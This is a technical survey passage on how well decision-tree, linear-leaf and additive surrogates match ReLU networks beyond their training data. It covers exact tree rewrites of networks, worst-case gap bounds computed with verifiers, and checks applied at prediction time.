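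The results on computer code were more mixed. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified one attention component at a time by projection. Among characters that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified models agreed with it more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. They found no such drop in agreement on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues about which bracket comes next. Agreement fell most where the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying a single component reduced agreement on these names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

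Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, studied tools that approximate a layer's output as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. They fitted one to a small ReLU network on ordinary inputs, then gradually rotated and rescaled the input distribution. The tool's reconstruction error grew with the size of the shift. Realigning the dictionary with the directions the network uses on the new inputs kept the error nearly flat.

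They also tested the correction on language models, using about 2,000 unlabelled examples of a layer's output on new text. To measure fidelity, they replaced the layer's output with its reconstruction and recorded how much the model's prediction loss changed. For GPT-2 Small on financial filings, the correction reduced this change in loss from 0.020 to 0.001. For the larger Pythia-1.4B, the change fell only from 0.030 to 0.023.

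## Surrogates built from linear pieces

If a tree's leaves store linear functions instead of constants, the surrogate extrapolates linearly, as the network does. A ReLU network can even be rewritten exactly as such a tree, though the tree is usually far too large to read.

### Trees with a linear function in each leaf

Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, compare four algorithms that fit such trees to another model's outputs. Each algorithm starts with all the inputs in one node, fits a linear regression to the outputs there, splits the node in two and repeats the procedure on both sides. The algorithm SLIM tries every feature $j$ and every candidate threshold $s$. It keeps the pair with the smallest total squared error after a separate regression on each side:

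$$\min_{j,\,s}\left[\min_{\theta_l}\sum_{x_{ij}\le s}\big(f(x_i)-\theta_l\cdot x_i\big)^2+\min_{\theta_r}\sum_{x_{ij}>s}\big(f(x_i)-\theta_r\cdot x_i\big)^2\right]$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the copied model's output, and each $\theta$ holds a regression's coefficients, including its constant. The other three algorithms, GUIDE, MOB and CTree, first choose a feature with a statistical test and then look for a threshold on that feature alone. This avoids the exhaustive search's bias towards features with many distinct values, which offer more chances of a good split by luck.

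Herbinger and colleagues copied XGBoost models and regressions that contained the correct interactions, but not neural networks. One target was $x_1 + 4x_2 + 3x_2x_3$, with all features between −1 and 1. The table gives SLIM's average number of leaves and its fidelity on test inputs from the same range, for three values of the stopping threshold γ.

| γ | Leaves, copy of regression | R² | Leaves, copy of XGBoost | R² |
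|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.963 | 2.3 | 0.963 |
| 0.10 | 12.1 | 0.996 | 7.3 | 0.981 |
| 0.05 | 15.7 | 0.999 | 14.3 | 0.991 |

A short calculation reproduces the figures for the regression. A single linear function captures everything except the product $3x_2x_3$, which accounts for 15% of the variance. Splitting $x_3$ at zero reduces the remaining squared error to a quarter of its value, and each later split does the same within its node. Two leaves therefore give an R² of 1 − 0.15/4 = 0.963, and sixteen give 1 − 0.15/256 = 0.999.

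The jump from two leaves to twelve comes from the stopping rule. A split must improve the fit by at least γ times the improvement from the split above it (Loibl, 2023, *Interpretation of black box models using tree-based surrogate models*, a master's thesis on the same algorithms). For this target, each improvement is one eighth (0.125) of the previous one, so the tree stops after one split when γ is 0.15 and continues when γ is 0.10.

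Smooth interactions therefore need many leaves, and both works warn that this makes the trees hard to interpret. For a second target, whose slopes changed abruptly at a threshold, SLIM and GUIDE needed only four leaves. MOB and CTree mostly split on a different feature and ended up with more leaves and lower fidelity. A ReLU network's slopes also change abruptly, but usually along slanted surfaces, which single-feature splits can only approximate in steps. Trees that copy networks with several input features will probably need at least as many leaves as in the smooth case.

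### Matching the last slope

None of these tests went beyond the training range, but the earlier network $2\max(0, x) - \max(0, x-1)$ shows what would happen there. It has slope 2 for $x$ between 0 and 1 and slope 1 for $x > 1$, and the training range is 0 to 2. The table compares the eight-leaf tree with constant leaves to three two-leaf trees that fit a least-squares line in each leaf.

| Surrogate | Fidelity from 0 to 2 | Last slope | Gap at 10 | Gap at 100 | Gap at −8 |
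|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight constants | 0.983 | 0 | 8.1 | 98.1 | 0.25 |
| Two lines, split at 0.5 | 0.992 | 1.26 | 2.2 | 25.5 | 16 |
| Two lines, split at 0.8 | 0.999 | 1.07 | 0.6 | 7.3 | 16 |
| Two lines, split at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

With the split at 1, each leaf lies inside one of the network's linear regions. The network's outputs contain no noise, so least squares recovers its function exactly, and the gap is zero at every positive $x$. With the split at 0.5, the right-hand leaf includes the kink and its slope is too steep by 0.26, so the gap grows by 0.26 per unit of $x$, despite a fidelity of 0.992.

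SLIM's search would find the split at 1. A learner that first chooses its threshold as if the leaves were constant, then fits a line in each leaf, would put the split near 0.8. Numata and Tanaka fit their trees the second way because it takes far fewer regressions.

On the left, all three trees with linear leaves do much worse than the constants. The network is flat below 0, but no training input lies there, so the left-hand leaf keeps its slope of 2 there. Fitting on artificial inputs below 0 would reveal the flat piece. An analyst who has the weights could also compute the network's slope at −1 and add a leaf for it.

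### Continuing the line or holding it level

An alternative is to truncate the surrogate by holding its output at the value it has at the edge of the data. The risk that truncation addresses is an old concern. Numata and Tanaka cite a 2007 paper on it by Loh, Chen and Zheng, *Extrapolation errors in linear model trees*.

Suppose the surrogate matches the network at the edge, and beyond it the network has slope $a$ and the leaf has slope $a'$. At a distance $h$ from the edge, the gap is $|a - a'|\,h$ if the leaf's line continues and $|a|\,h$ if truncation holds the output level. Continuing the line gives a smaller gap whenever $a'$ lies between 0 and $2a$, so it is better even when the leaf's slope is wrong by almost 100%. Truncation is better if the leaf's slope has the wrong sign or the network is flat.

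The analyst normally doesn't know $a$ but may know how reliable the leaf's slope is. If the slope's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the mean squared gap is $\sigma^2h^2$ for the continued line and $a^2h^2$ for the level one. Continuing the line is better on average if $\sigma < |a|$. A compromise that multiplies the leaf's slope by $a^2/(a^2 + \sigma^2)$ is better than either. These results assume that the network has no further kinks. Truncation also makes the surrogate bounded again, so its gap from a network with a sloping tail still grows without limit.

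Numata and Tanaka reduce the error from bad slopes by fitting many trees with random thresholds and taking the median of their outputs. Far enough along a ray, each tree's output is linear and the outputs are ordered by slope. The median output then has the median slope, so a few trees with extreme slopes have little effect on it.

They tested this method on the solubility of 1,290 chemical compounds. In each of ten random test sets, they used an anomaly detector to pick out the 65 to 85 unfamiliar compounds. On those compounds, R² against the measured solubility was 0.843 for the new method, 0.837 for a random forest and 0.851 for extra trees, a similar method with constant leaves. These differences are well within the variation between test sets. A single linear regression scored 0.800.

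The new method was clearly better on one compound, a polychlorinated biphenyl that was less soluble than anything in the training data. Solubility falls as such molecules gain chlorine atoms, and the linear leaves continued that trend, while a forest cannot predict a value below its lowest training target. The anomaly detector also flags compounds that combine ordinary values in unusual ways. For those compounds, it does little harm that a forest's predictions stay constant beyond the training range, which may be why the overall gain was so small.

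### Writing a network exactly as a tree

If a tree's tests may use weighted sums of features, the tree does not need to be fitted. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) describes equivalent trees for fully connected and convolutional networks. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network can be written as a tree with an affine function in each leaf, with the same output for every input. The gap between tree and network is therefore zero along every ray.

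The conversion uses one level of the tree for each hidden unit. The test at that level is whether the unit's weighted sum is positive. After the last test the activation pattern is known, and the leaf stores the affine function for that pattern. Take the earlier network with two features and three hidden units:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1) - 3\max(0,\ x_1 - x_2 - 10) + \max(0,\ 2 - x_1)$$

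Its tree tests $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, then $x_1 - x_2 > 10$, then $x_1 < 2$. Adding up the active units gives the leaves:

| Active units | Function in the leaf | Occurs for features from 0 to 3? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| 3 | $-x_1 + 2$ | Yes |
| 2 | $-3x_1 + 3x_2 + 30$ | No |
| 2 and 3 | $-4x_1 + 3x_2 + 32$ | No |
| 1 | $2x_1 + 2x_2 - 2$ | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | $x_1 + 2x_2$ | Yes |
| 1 and 2 | $-x_1 + 5x_2 + 28$ | No |
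| All three | No input reaches this leaf | No |

Three yes/no tests allow eight patterns, but the three units are never all active, because units 1 and 2 are both active only when $x_1$ exceeds 5.5, where unit 3 is inactive. The tree therefore has seven leaves. The leaf with no active units is a triangle, and the other six are unbounded and contain all of the network's tails.

Only three of the leaves occur in the training square, and practical methods build only the part of the tree that the training data reach. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, list the linear functions for the patterns found in the training data and do not map the areas without data. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, also build branches only for patterns found in the training data, and note that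 more branches can be added for new patterns.

In the example, every training input fails the second test, so the test looks redundant. If an analyst deleted it, the tree would output 58 at the point (30, 0), where the network outputs −2. If the analyst keeps it, that input reaches a missing branch, which is a useful warning that the input lies in a region with no training data. The missing function can be computed from the network's weights.

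### What exactness costs

In deeper networks the later tests differ between branches, because the sum a second-layer unit receives depends on which first-layer units are active. Sudjianto and colleagues work through a network with two features, two units in the first layer and four in the second. Where both first-layer units are active, the boundaries of the four second-layer units cross and form 11 regions. In each of the two cases where only one is active, the four boundaries are parallel and form 5 strips. Where neither is active, the output is constant, which adds one region. The network therefore has 11 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 22 regions, out of 64 conceivable activation patterns.

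The number of leaves rises quickly with the size of the network. A single hidden layer of $m$ units divides the space of $d$ features into at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{m}{k}$$

regions. For 20 units this is 211 with two features and 616,666 with ten. Each path then consists of 20 tests, and each test can involve every feature. A person could check any one of them but could hardly keep a whole path in mind.

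Trained networks use fewer regions than the maximum, but still a lot. Sudjianto and colleagues counted the linear functions needed to cover the training data of four networks:

| Data | Features | Hidden units | Training examples | Linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial wave | 1 | 160 | 1,600 | 64 |
| Two circles | 2 | 160 | 1,600 | 530 |
| Boston house prices | 13 | 40 | about 400 | 155 |
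| FICO credit applications | 35 | 160 | about 7,900 | 7,423 |

The credit network has almost one linear function per applicant, and 98% of its regions contained either a single applicant or only one kind of outcome. Sudjianto and colleagues simplify such networks by merging neighbouring regions with similar coefficients, but the merged model is again an approximation, and its tails may differ from the original network's.

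Another option is to train a simpler network. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2021) reports that penalising nonzero weights reduced the number of linear pieces on the circles data to just over ten, not counting constant pieces. This produces a different network rather than a readable copy of the existing one.

Computing time is less of an obstacle. In Monke and colleagues' tests on small classification tasks, running time grew roughly with the number of hidden units to the power 1.3 to 1.5. By extrapolation, they estimate that 10,000 units would take 3 to 30 minutes, although memory use could reach 630 gigabytes. The trees reproduced the networks' outputs up to rounding error. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that such trees may be too complex to understand, so they summarise them by feature. A feature's effect in a leaf is its coefficient there, and its contribution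 to a prediction is that coefficient times the feature's value. For a leaf that contains the far end of a ray, the tail slope is the sum of the leaf's coefficients, each multiplied by the ray's direction in that feature.

### Constant leaves from a network's gradients

A ReLU network can also be turned into a tree with constant leaves. Inside a linear region, the gradients of the hidden units are constant, so anything computed from them alone is constant too. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, feed these gradients into a second function that produces the output. They prove that these "locally constant networks" can represent exactly the same functions as oblique trees, whose tests also use weighted sums of features.

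One of their examples has two hidden units with the sums

$$z_1 = x_1 - x_2 + 1, \qquad z_2 = -4x_1 + x_2 + 4 + 4\max(0,\ z_1)$$

The tree first tests whether $z_1 \ge 0$. If $z_1 < 0$, the second test is $-4x_1 + x_2 + 4 \ge 0$. If $z_1 \ge 0$, the last term adds $4z_1$, and the second test becomes $-3x_2 + 8 \ge 0$. Two units produce three different tests and four leaves. With $M$ units arranged this way, the tree has $2^M$ leaves, so ten units give 1,024. But the tests share their weights, so ten units cannot represent every tree of that size. The general construction uses one unit per test, so a tree of depth ten needs 1,023 units.

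Lee and Jaakkola's result shows where ReLU networks and oblique trees differ. Both can divide the input space along the same surfaces, but the network is linear within each cell and continuous across boundaries, while the tree has a separate constant in each cell. The one-feature network in the earlier table has gradients of 0, 2 and 1 in its three regions. A function of the gradient can assign any constant to each region. The last constant applies to every $x$ above 1, so the resulting model has a tail slope of zero even though it is built from ReLU units.

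The researchers also trained a version that outputs the linear functions themselves. They measured how accurately each version predicted properties of molecules, not how closely it matched another network. The linear version did better on three of four classification tasks. The constant version did better on the fourth and on a regression task, where its typical error was 1.51, against 1.63 for the linear version. The classification features were 2,048 yes/no indicators of chemical substructures, which cannot leave their range, so the classification results provide little evidence about behavior in the tails.

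### The cost of a hard edge

Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, asks how large the weights of a ReLU network with one hidden layer of any width must be to imitate a tree. The paper measures this with the Radon total variation, which is essentially the smallest possible value of half the sum of the squared weights, excluding the constant terms. For a function of one feature that is flat at both ends, this equals the total change of slope along the curve.

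Suppose a tree jumps from 0 to 1 at age 52.5. A network can approximate the jump with a ramp of width $w$ and slope $1/w$. The slope changes by $1/w$ at each end of the ramp, so the absolute changes add up to $2/w$. This sum is 2 for a ramp one year wide, 200 for a ramp a hundredth of a year wide, and infinite for the jump itself. Kumar proves that the corresponding measure is also infinite for a box in any number of features.

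Copying only the tree's labels is much cheaper. Take a leaf that says yes to customers who are at least 52.5 years old and earn at least $40,000. With income in thousands of dollars, the score

$$-\max(0,\ 52.5 - \text{age}) - \max(0,\ 40 - \text{income})$$

is 0 for these customers and negative for everyone else. Saying yes when the score is at least 0 reproduces the tree's label for every possible customer, with two hidden units and moderate weights. The scores themselves still differ without limit, because the network's keeps falling as income drops further below 40 while the tree's stays constant. Kumar constructs a smooth score that recovers a box in the same way and also approaches 0 outside it, at a finite cost. The upper bound on that cost rises steeply as the edges become sharper, especially with many features.

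Kumar trained networks with 8 to 256 hidden units to recognise a box in five features. Half the sum of the squared weights rose from 24.1 for the narrowest network to 374.8 for the widest. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because a wider network has more weights to add up whatever it learns, and because the sum was computed from the weights that training found, not the smallest ones that would give the same function.

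A ReLU network can match a tree's flat tails much more easily than its hard edges. The one-year-wide ramp matches the tree exactly at every age more than half a year from the threshold, including all ages beyond the training data. A tree with constant leaves, however large, cannot match a sloping tail.

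## Bounding the disagreement over a chosen set of inputs

A tree with constant leaves cannot follow a network's sloping tail forever, but an analyst may only need it to do so up to some limit, such as age 110. On a limited set of inputs, the gap between the tree and the network has a largest value, which a computer can often calculate or at least bound. Unlike a fidelity score, which gives rare inputs little weight, the largest gap takes every input in the set into account.

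### The maximum deviation of two models

Wei and colleagues compare a model $f$ with a reference model $f_0$ that experts already trust. They choose a set $C$ of inputs and look for the maximum deviation

$$\max_{x \in C} D(f(x), f_0(x))$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two outputs. The set should contain every input that the model could conceivably receive, including very unlikely ones such as a patient with a body temperature of 27 °C. It can also cover a population missing from the training data, such as women if the developers trained the model only on men.

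For data with many features, Wei and colleagues build $C$ from boxes around the test examples. They scale each numeric feature to a standard deviation of 1, then include an input in $C$ if it lies within $r$ of some test example in every feature. With $r = 0$ the set is just the test data, and with unlimited $r$ it is the whole input space.

For two ordinary trees, the calculation is exact. Each leaf covers a box of inputs and has a constant output, so both trees' outputs are constant wherever a leaf of one overlaps a leaf of the other. The computer lists the overlaps that contain inputs from $C$ and takes the largest difference between the two outputs. A tree with 8 leaves and a tree with 50 have at most 400 overlaps.

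An additive model takes a little more work. Inside one leaf the tree outputs a constant $c$, so the task is to find the additive model's highest and lowest outputs there. In a box, each feature can take any value in its interval regardless of the others, so the computer can optimise one curve at a time:

$$\text{highest} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \max s_j(x_j), \qquad \text{lowest} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \min s_j(x_j)$$

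Suppose $\beta_0 = 4$, the curve for age runs from 0 to 3 within the leaf, and the curve for income runs from −1 to 2. The additive model's outputs then lie between 3 and 9. If the tree outputs 5, the largest gap in this leaf is 4. If $C$ consists of many boxes, the computer repeats this calculation for each overlap between a box and a leaf.

### Mortgages and incomes

The mortgage comparison described earlier used a reference tree with eight leaves and an explainable boosting machine as the additive model. For the leaf with a constant approval probability of 0.652, the table shows the applicants whose probability under the additive model was furthest below that value.

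| $r$ | Debt relative to income | Loan relative to property value | Property value | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 95% | $415,000 | $77,000 |
| 0.1 | about 46% | 100–101% | $120,000 | at most $28,500 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 52% | 100–101% | $120,000 | at most $28,500 |

As the set grew, the worst case moved to the edges of the leaf, because most of the additive model's curves only rise or only fall. It moved to the neighbourhood of a different applicant, because a change of 0.1 standard deviations cannot turn a $415,000 house into a $120,000 one.

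The second study used census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The worst-case inputs revealed a probable fault in the additive model. In one leaf, the reference tree gave a 99.6% probability of a high income. For $r \geq 0.8$, the inputs with the largest deviation in that leaf had capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759, where the additive model's curve dips oddly. People who report such losses usually have high incomes, so Wei and colleagues suspect the dip is an artefact. At $r = 0$, the worst input had no capital loss, so a comparison on the test data alone would not have pointed to the dip.

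Boxes also contain impossible inputs, so a large maximum deviation can overstate the practical risk. In the census data, some of the inputs with the largest deviations were labeled both "female" and "husband", although that combination contributed little to the deviation.

### A tree against a ReLU network

Both studies compare interpretable models with each other. Wei and colleagues leave neural networks to future work, and note that existing verification methods in effect compare a single network with a constant. For a tree surrogate that is nearly enough, because the tree *is* constant within each leaf. With leaves $R_m$ and outputs $c_m$, the largest gap is

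$$\max_{x \in C} |f(x) - g(x)| = \max_m \max\Big(\max_{x \in R_m \cap C} f(x) - c_m,\ \ c_m - \min_{x \in R_m \cap C} f(x)\Big)$$

Bounding the disagreement between the tree and the network therefore reduces to finding the network's highest and lowest outputs in each leaf.

For inputs from 0 to 4, the earlier network $2\max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 1)$ and its eight-leaf tree differ by at most 2.125. The tree's last leaf outputs 2.875 for every input from 1.75 to 4, while the network rises from 2.75 to 5. The largest gap in that leaf is therefore 5 − 2.875 = 2.125, at input 4. No other leaf has a gap above 0.25.

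If a leaf extends without limit in a direction where the network's tail slope is not zero, the maximum disagreement is infinite. The analyst therefore has to set a limit for each such feature, and the maximum depends on that limit. In the example, raising the limit from 4 to 10 raises the maximum from 2.125 to 8.125.

Programs called verifiers can search the leaves. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) uses the verifier Marabou. It accepts a lower and an upper bound for each feature, which is how a tree describes a leaf. To test a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the analyst checks separately whether the network's output can rise above $c_m + \varepsilon$ and whether it can fall below $c_m - \varepsilon$ anywhere in the leaf. For each check, Marabou returns a proof that the output cannot, an input for which it does, or no answer. It always gave an answer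 for the paper's networks, which had one layer of ten ReLU units. Repeating the test with different tolerances narrows down the maximum disagreement in the leaf.

Other verifiers calculate bounds directly. The crudest method bounds each unit separately. In the last leaf, $2\max(0, x)$ lies between 3.5 and 8 and $\max(0, x - 1)$ between 0.75 and 3, so the network's output lies between 0.5 and 7.25. The gap is therefore at most 4.375, about twice the true maximum, because the calculation combines $x = 4$ in one unit with $x = 1.75$ in the other. Verifiers in the CROWN family, which *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes as state of the art, bound units by linear functions of the input. Both units are active throughout this leaf, so the linear bound is exactly $x + 1$ and gives the true maximum gap of 2.125.

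A unit that switches on or off inside the leaf needs an approximation. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) works through the sum of $\max(0, x_1 - 3/4)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - 3/4)$, with both features between 0 and 1. Each unit lies on or below the straight line $x_i/4$ that joins its two endpoints, so the sum cannot exceed 1/2. If a leaf covering this square outputs 0.25, the gap there is at most 0.25, and here that bound is exact. In larger networks, such approximations allow combinations of unit values that no input produces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that they must never exclude a combination that does occur, so the resulting bound on the gap can be too high but not too low.

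### How hard the check is

A leaf with tolerance $\varepsilon$ is a rule of the form "if the features lie in these intervals, the output lies between $c_m - \varepsilon$ and $c_m + \varepsilon$". *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that checking such rules against a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP. Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, although researchers had been extracting them for thirty years.

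The proof also suggests why small networks are manageable. Once we know which units are active at a counterexample, the remaining conditions are all linear, and a standard algorithm can find the input quickly. The search is difficult because $N$ units can have up to $2^N$ activation patterns. This difficulty comes from the complicated model rather than the readable one. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, testing whether two trees are equal everywhere takes polynomial time, but the same test for a tree and a tree ensemble is already NP-hard.

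The method also works for leaves with linear functions, because subtracting a linear function from the network leaves another piecewise linear function. Additive surrogates are harder to handle because they can have so many pieces. If ten features have curves with 32 steps each, the surrogate is constant on about $10^{15}$ separate boxes. If the curves are piecewise linear, the surrogate is itself a ReLU network, and a verifier can bound the difference between the two networks. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) cites evidence that it is difficult to get tight bounds on this difference with standard verifiers. Differential verification, which tracks the difference from layer to layer, gives better bounds when the networks have the same architecture and similar weights, but an additive surrogate normally differs from its network in both.

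### Proofs about surrogates

A bound on the gap lets an analyst use what is known about the surrogate to draw conclusions about the network. If the gap is at most 0.5 on $C$ and the tree never outputs more than 7 there, the network never outputs more than 7.5. In 2022, Wei and colleagues knew of no explanation method that provided such a bound.

*Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (2026) trains surrogates to have a small worst-case error and reports a bound on it. The bound holds only if an optimiser finds the true maximum of the error, which becomes much harder as the number of features grows. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) uses CROWN to certify that the outputs of a network with 4.2 million parameters and a compressed copy with 67,000 differ by no more than a given tolerance, though the copy is no easier to interpret.

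*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) fitted small ReLU networks to parts of a transformer, then looked for short programs that computed the same thing. The programs for choosing a quotation mark and choosing a bracket agreed with all the examples used to select them, but a solver that checked every input in a limited domain confirmed only the bracket program. It found an input for which the other program chose a double quotation mark and the transformer a single one. The proof for brackets does not cover the whole transformer or inputs outside that domain.

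Farooq and Iqbal checked 18 properties of drone groups on their tree copies, and 16 held. The calculated collision probability was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. But this calculation alone proves nothing about the networks, because the 2.1% of decisions on which the trees and networks disagreed could include the situations in which drones collide. The leaf-by-leaf method would not apply directly either, because the trees test derived features, such as the distance to the nearest target, and a leaf is therefore not a box in the networks' input space.

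### Sampling instead of proof

If the network is too large for a verifier, or its weights are secret, an analyst can sample inputs from each leaf. If 6,900 random inputs from a leaf all have a gap below the tolerance, then with 99.9% confidence the gap exceeds the tolerance on less than 0.1% of the leaf's volume, because $0.999^{6900} \approx 0.001$. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) uses similar statistical guarantees for boxes extracted from randomised trees.

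The remaining 0.1% may contain the worst inputs. A linear function reaches its extremes at the corners of a box, where random points rarely fall. With ten features, the part of the box within 10% of a given corner in every feature has one ten-billionth of the volume.

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, concentrate their samples where the gap already looks large. They start from one input and its explanation and look for the largest box around that input in which the gap stays below a tolerance. They enlarge the box if they find no violation and shrink it if they do. In an artificial test with ten features, the correct box extended 0.1 in each direction. The adaptive method found this value with 10,000 queries, but with ten queries it returned 0.142, which is too large to be safe.

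### Describing where two models disagree

The maximum deviation identifies the worst inputs but does not describe all the regions where two models differ. *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023) describes these regions for classifiers using a pair of trees, one for each model, that share their upper splits. The trees separate once a single split can sort at least one model's labels perfectly. Where overlapping leaves from the two trees have different labels, the method outputs a rule such as "the models disagree if feature 22 is between 116 and 119 and feature 29 is below 0.1".

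Across the tests, the joint trees averaged 21 rules, compared with 337 for two separately fitted trees. Precision, the share of predicted disagreements that were real, was almost the same, but recall, the share of real disagreements that the rules found, was about 23% lower for the joint trees.

The results varied between data sets. A neural network and a boosted-tree model disagreed on 20% of people in the census data, and 18 rules found 88% of those cases with a precision of 96%. On a data set of waveforms, a neural network and a random forest disagreed on 11% of inputs, and the rules found only 2% of those cases. The rules tended to find a smaller share of disagreements when disagreements were rare, which is a concern for surrogates because a good surrogate seldom disagrees with its network. Haldar and colleagues fit and test the rules on samples from the same data, so the scores don't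 measure how well the rules work outside the training range.

### Checks at prediction time

Users of a surrogate can also check each new input before relying on the explanation. The simplest check compares every feature with its training range. It flags the bank's 75-year-old but passes the 22-year-old who earns $95,000. One outlier can weaken the check further, since a single 95-year-old in the training data would stop it from flagging any 80-year-old's age.

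The range check also raises false alarms. On a continuous feature, a new customer from the same population falls outside the range of $n$ earlier customers with probability $2/(n+1)$. With 1,000 earlier customers and 50 features, the check could flag up to a tenth of new customers from that population. Where the network's output is flat beyond the range, a flagged input may have no larger gap than the rest.

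To detect unseen combinations, the bank could divide each feature into bands and record which pairs of bands occur together. This flags the rich 22-year-old but can miss unseen combinations of three or more features. Suppose the data contain three yes/no features, coded 1 and 0, and every customer has either none or exactly two of them. Every pair of values then occurs in the data, so a new customer with all three features passes the check. Yet the unit $\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ outputs 1 for that customer and 0 for every customer in the data.

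Another option is to flag inputs that activate a set of ReLU units that no training input activates. This detects new linear regions directly, including those beyond a distant kink. It misses inputs that are far from the training data but still in a region that contains some of it, where the network's line continues while the tree stays level. It is also of little use for networks like the FICO credit network, which had almost one region per applicant, because it would probably flag most new applicants.

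If the network is still in use, the simplest safeguard is to run it alongside the surrogate and withhold the explanation when their outputs differ too much. This catches every large gap at the input itself, but it misses cases where the outputs agree only by coincidence. For example, the earlier network with three hidden units matches a tree with level output at $x_1 = 24$, but the network's output is falling there, while the tree implies that $x_1$ no longer matters.

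An analyst can combine these checks with a certified bound by using the same set for both. The verifier bounds the gap on all inputs within $r$ of the fitting data, and the program shows the surrogate's explanation only for inputs in that set. In the one-feature example, with data covering 0 to 2, the largest gap is the greater of 0.25 and $0.125 + r$. A tolerance of 0.5 therefore allows $r = 0.375$, and the program withholds explanations for inputs above 2.375. It also withholds them below −0.375, although the gap there is only 0.25, because the same radius applies on both sides. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting coverage, the share of test cases with an acceptable fit, alongside the regions where a surrogate is unreliable. Coverage on ordinary test cases would give little indication of how many unusual inputs go without an explanation, so the bank should count those separately.
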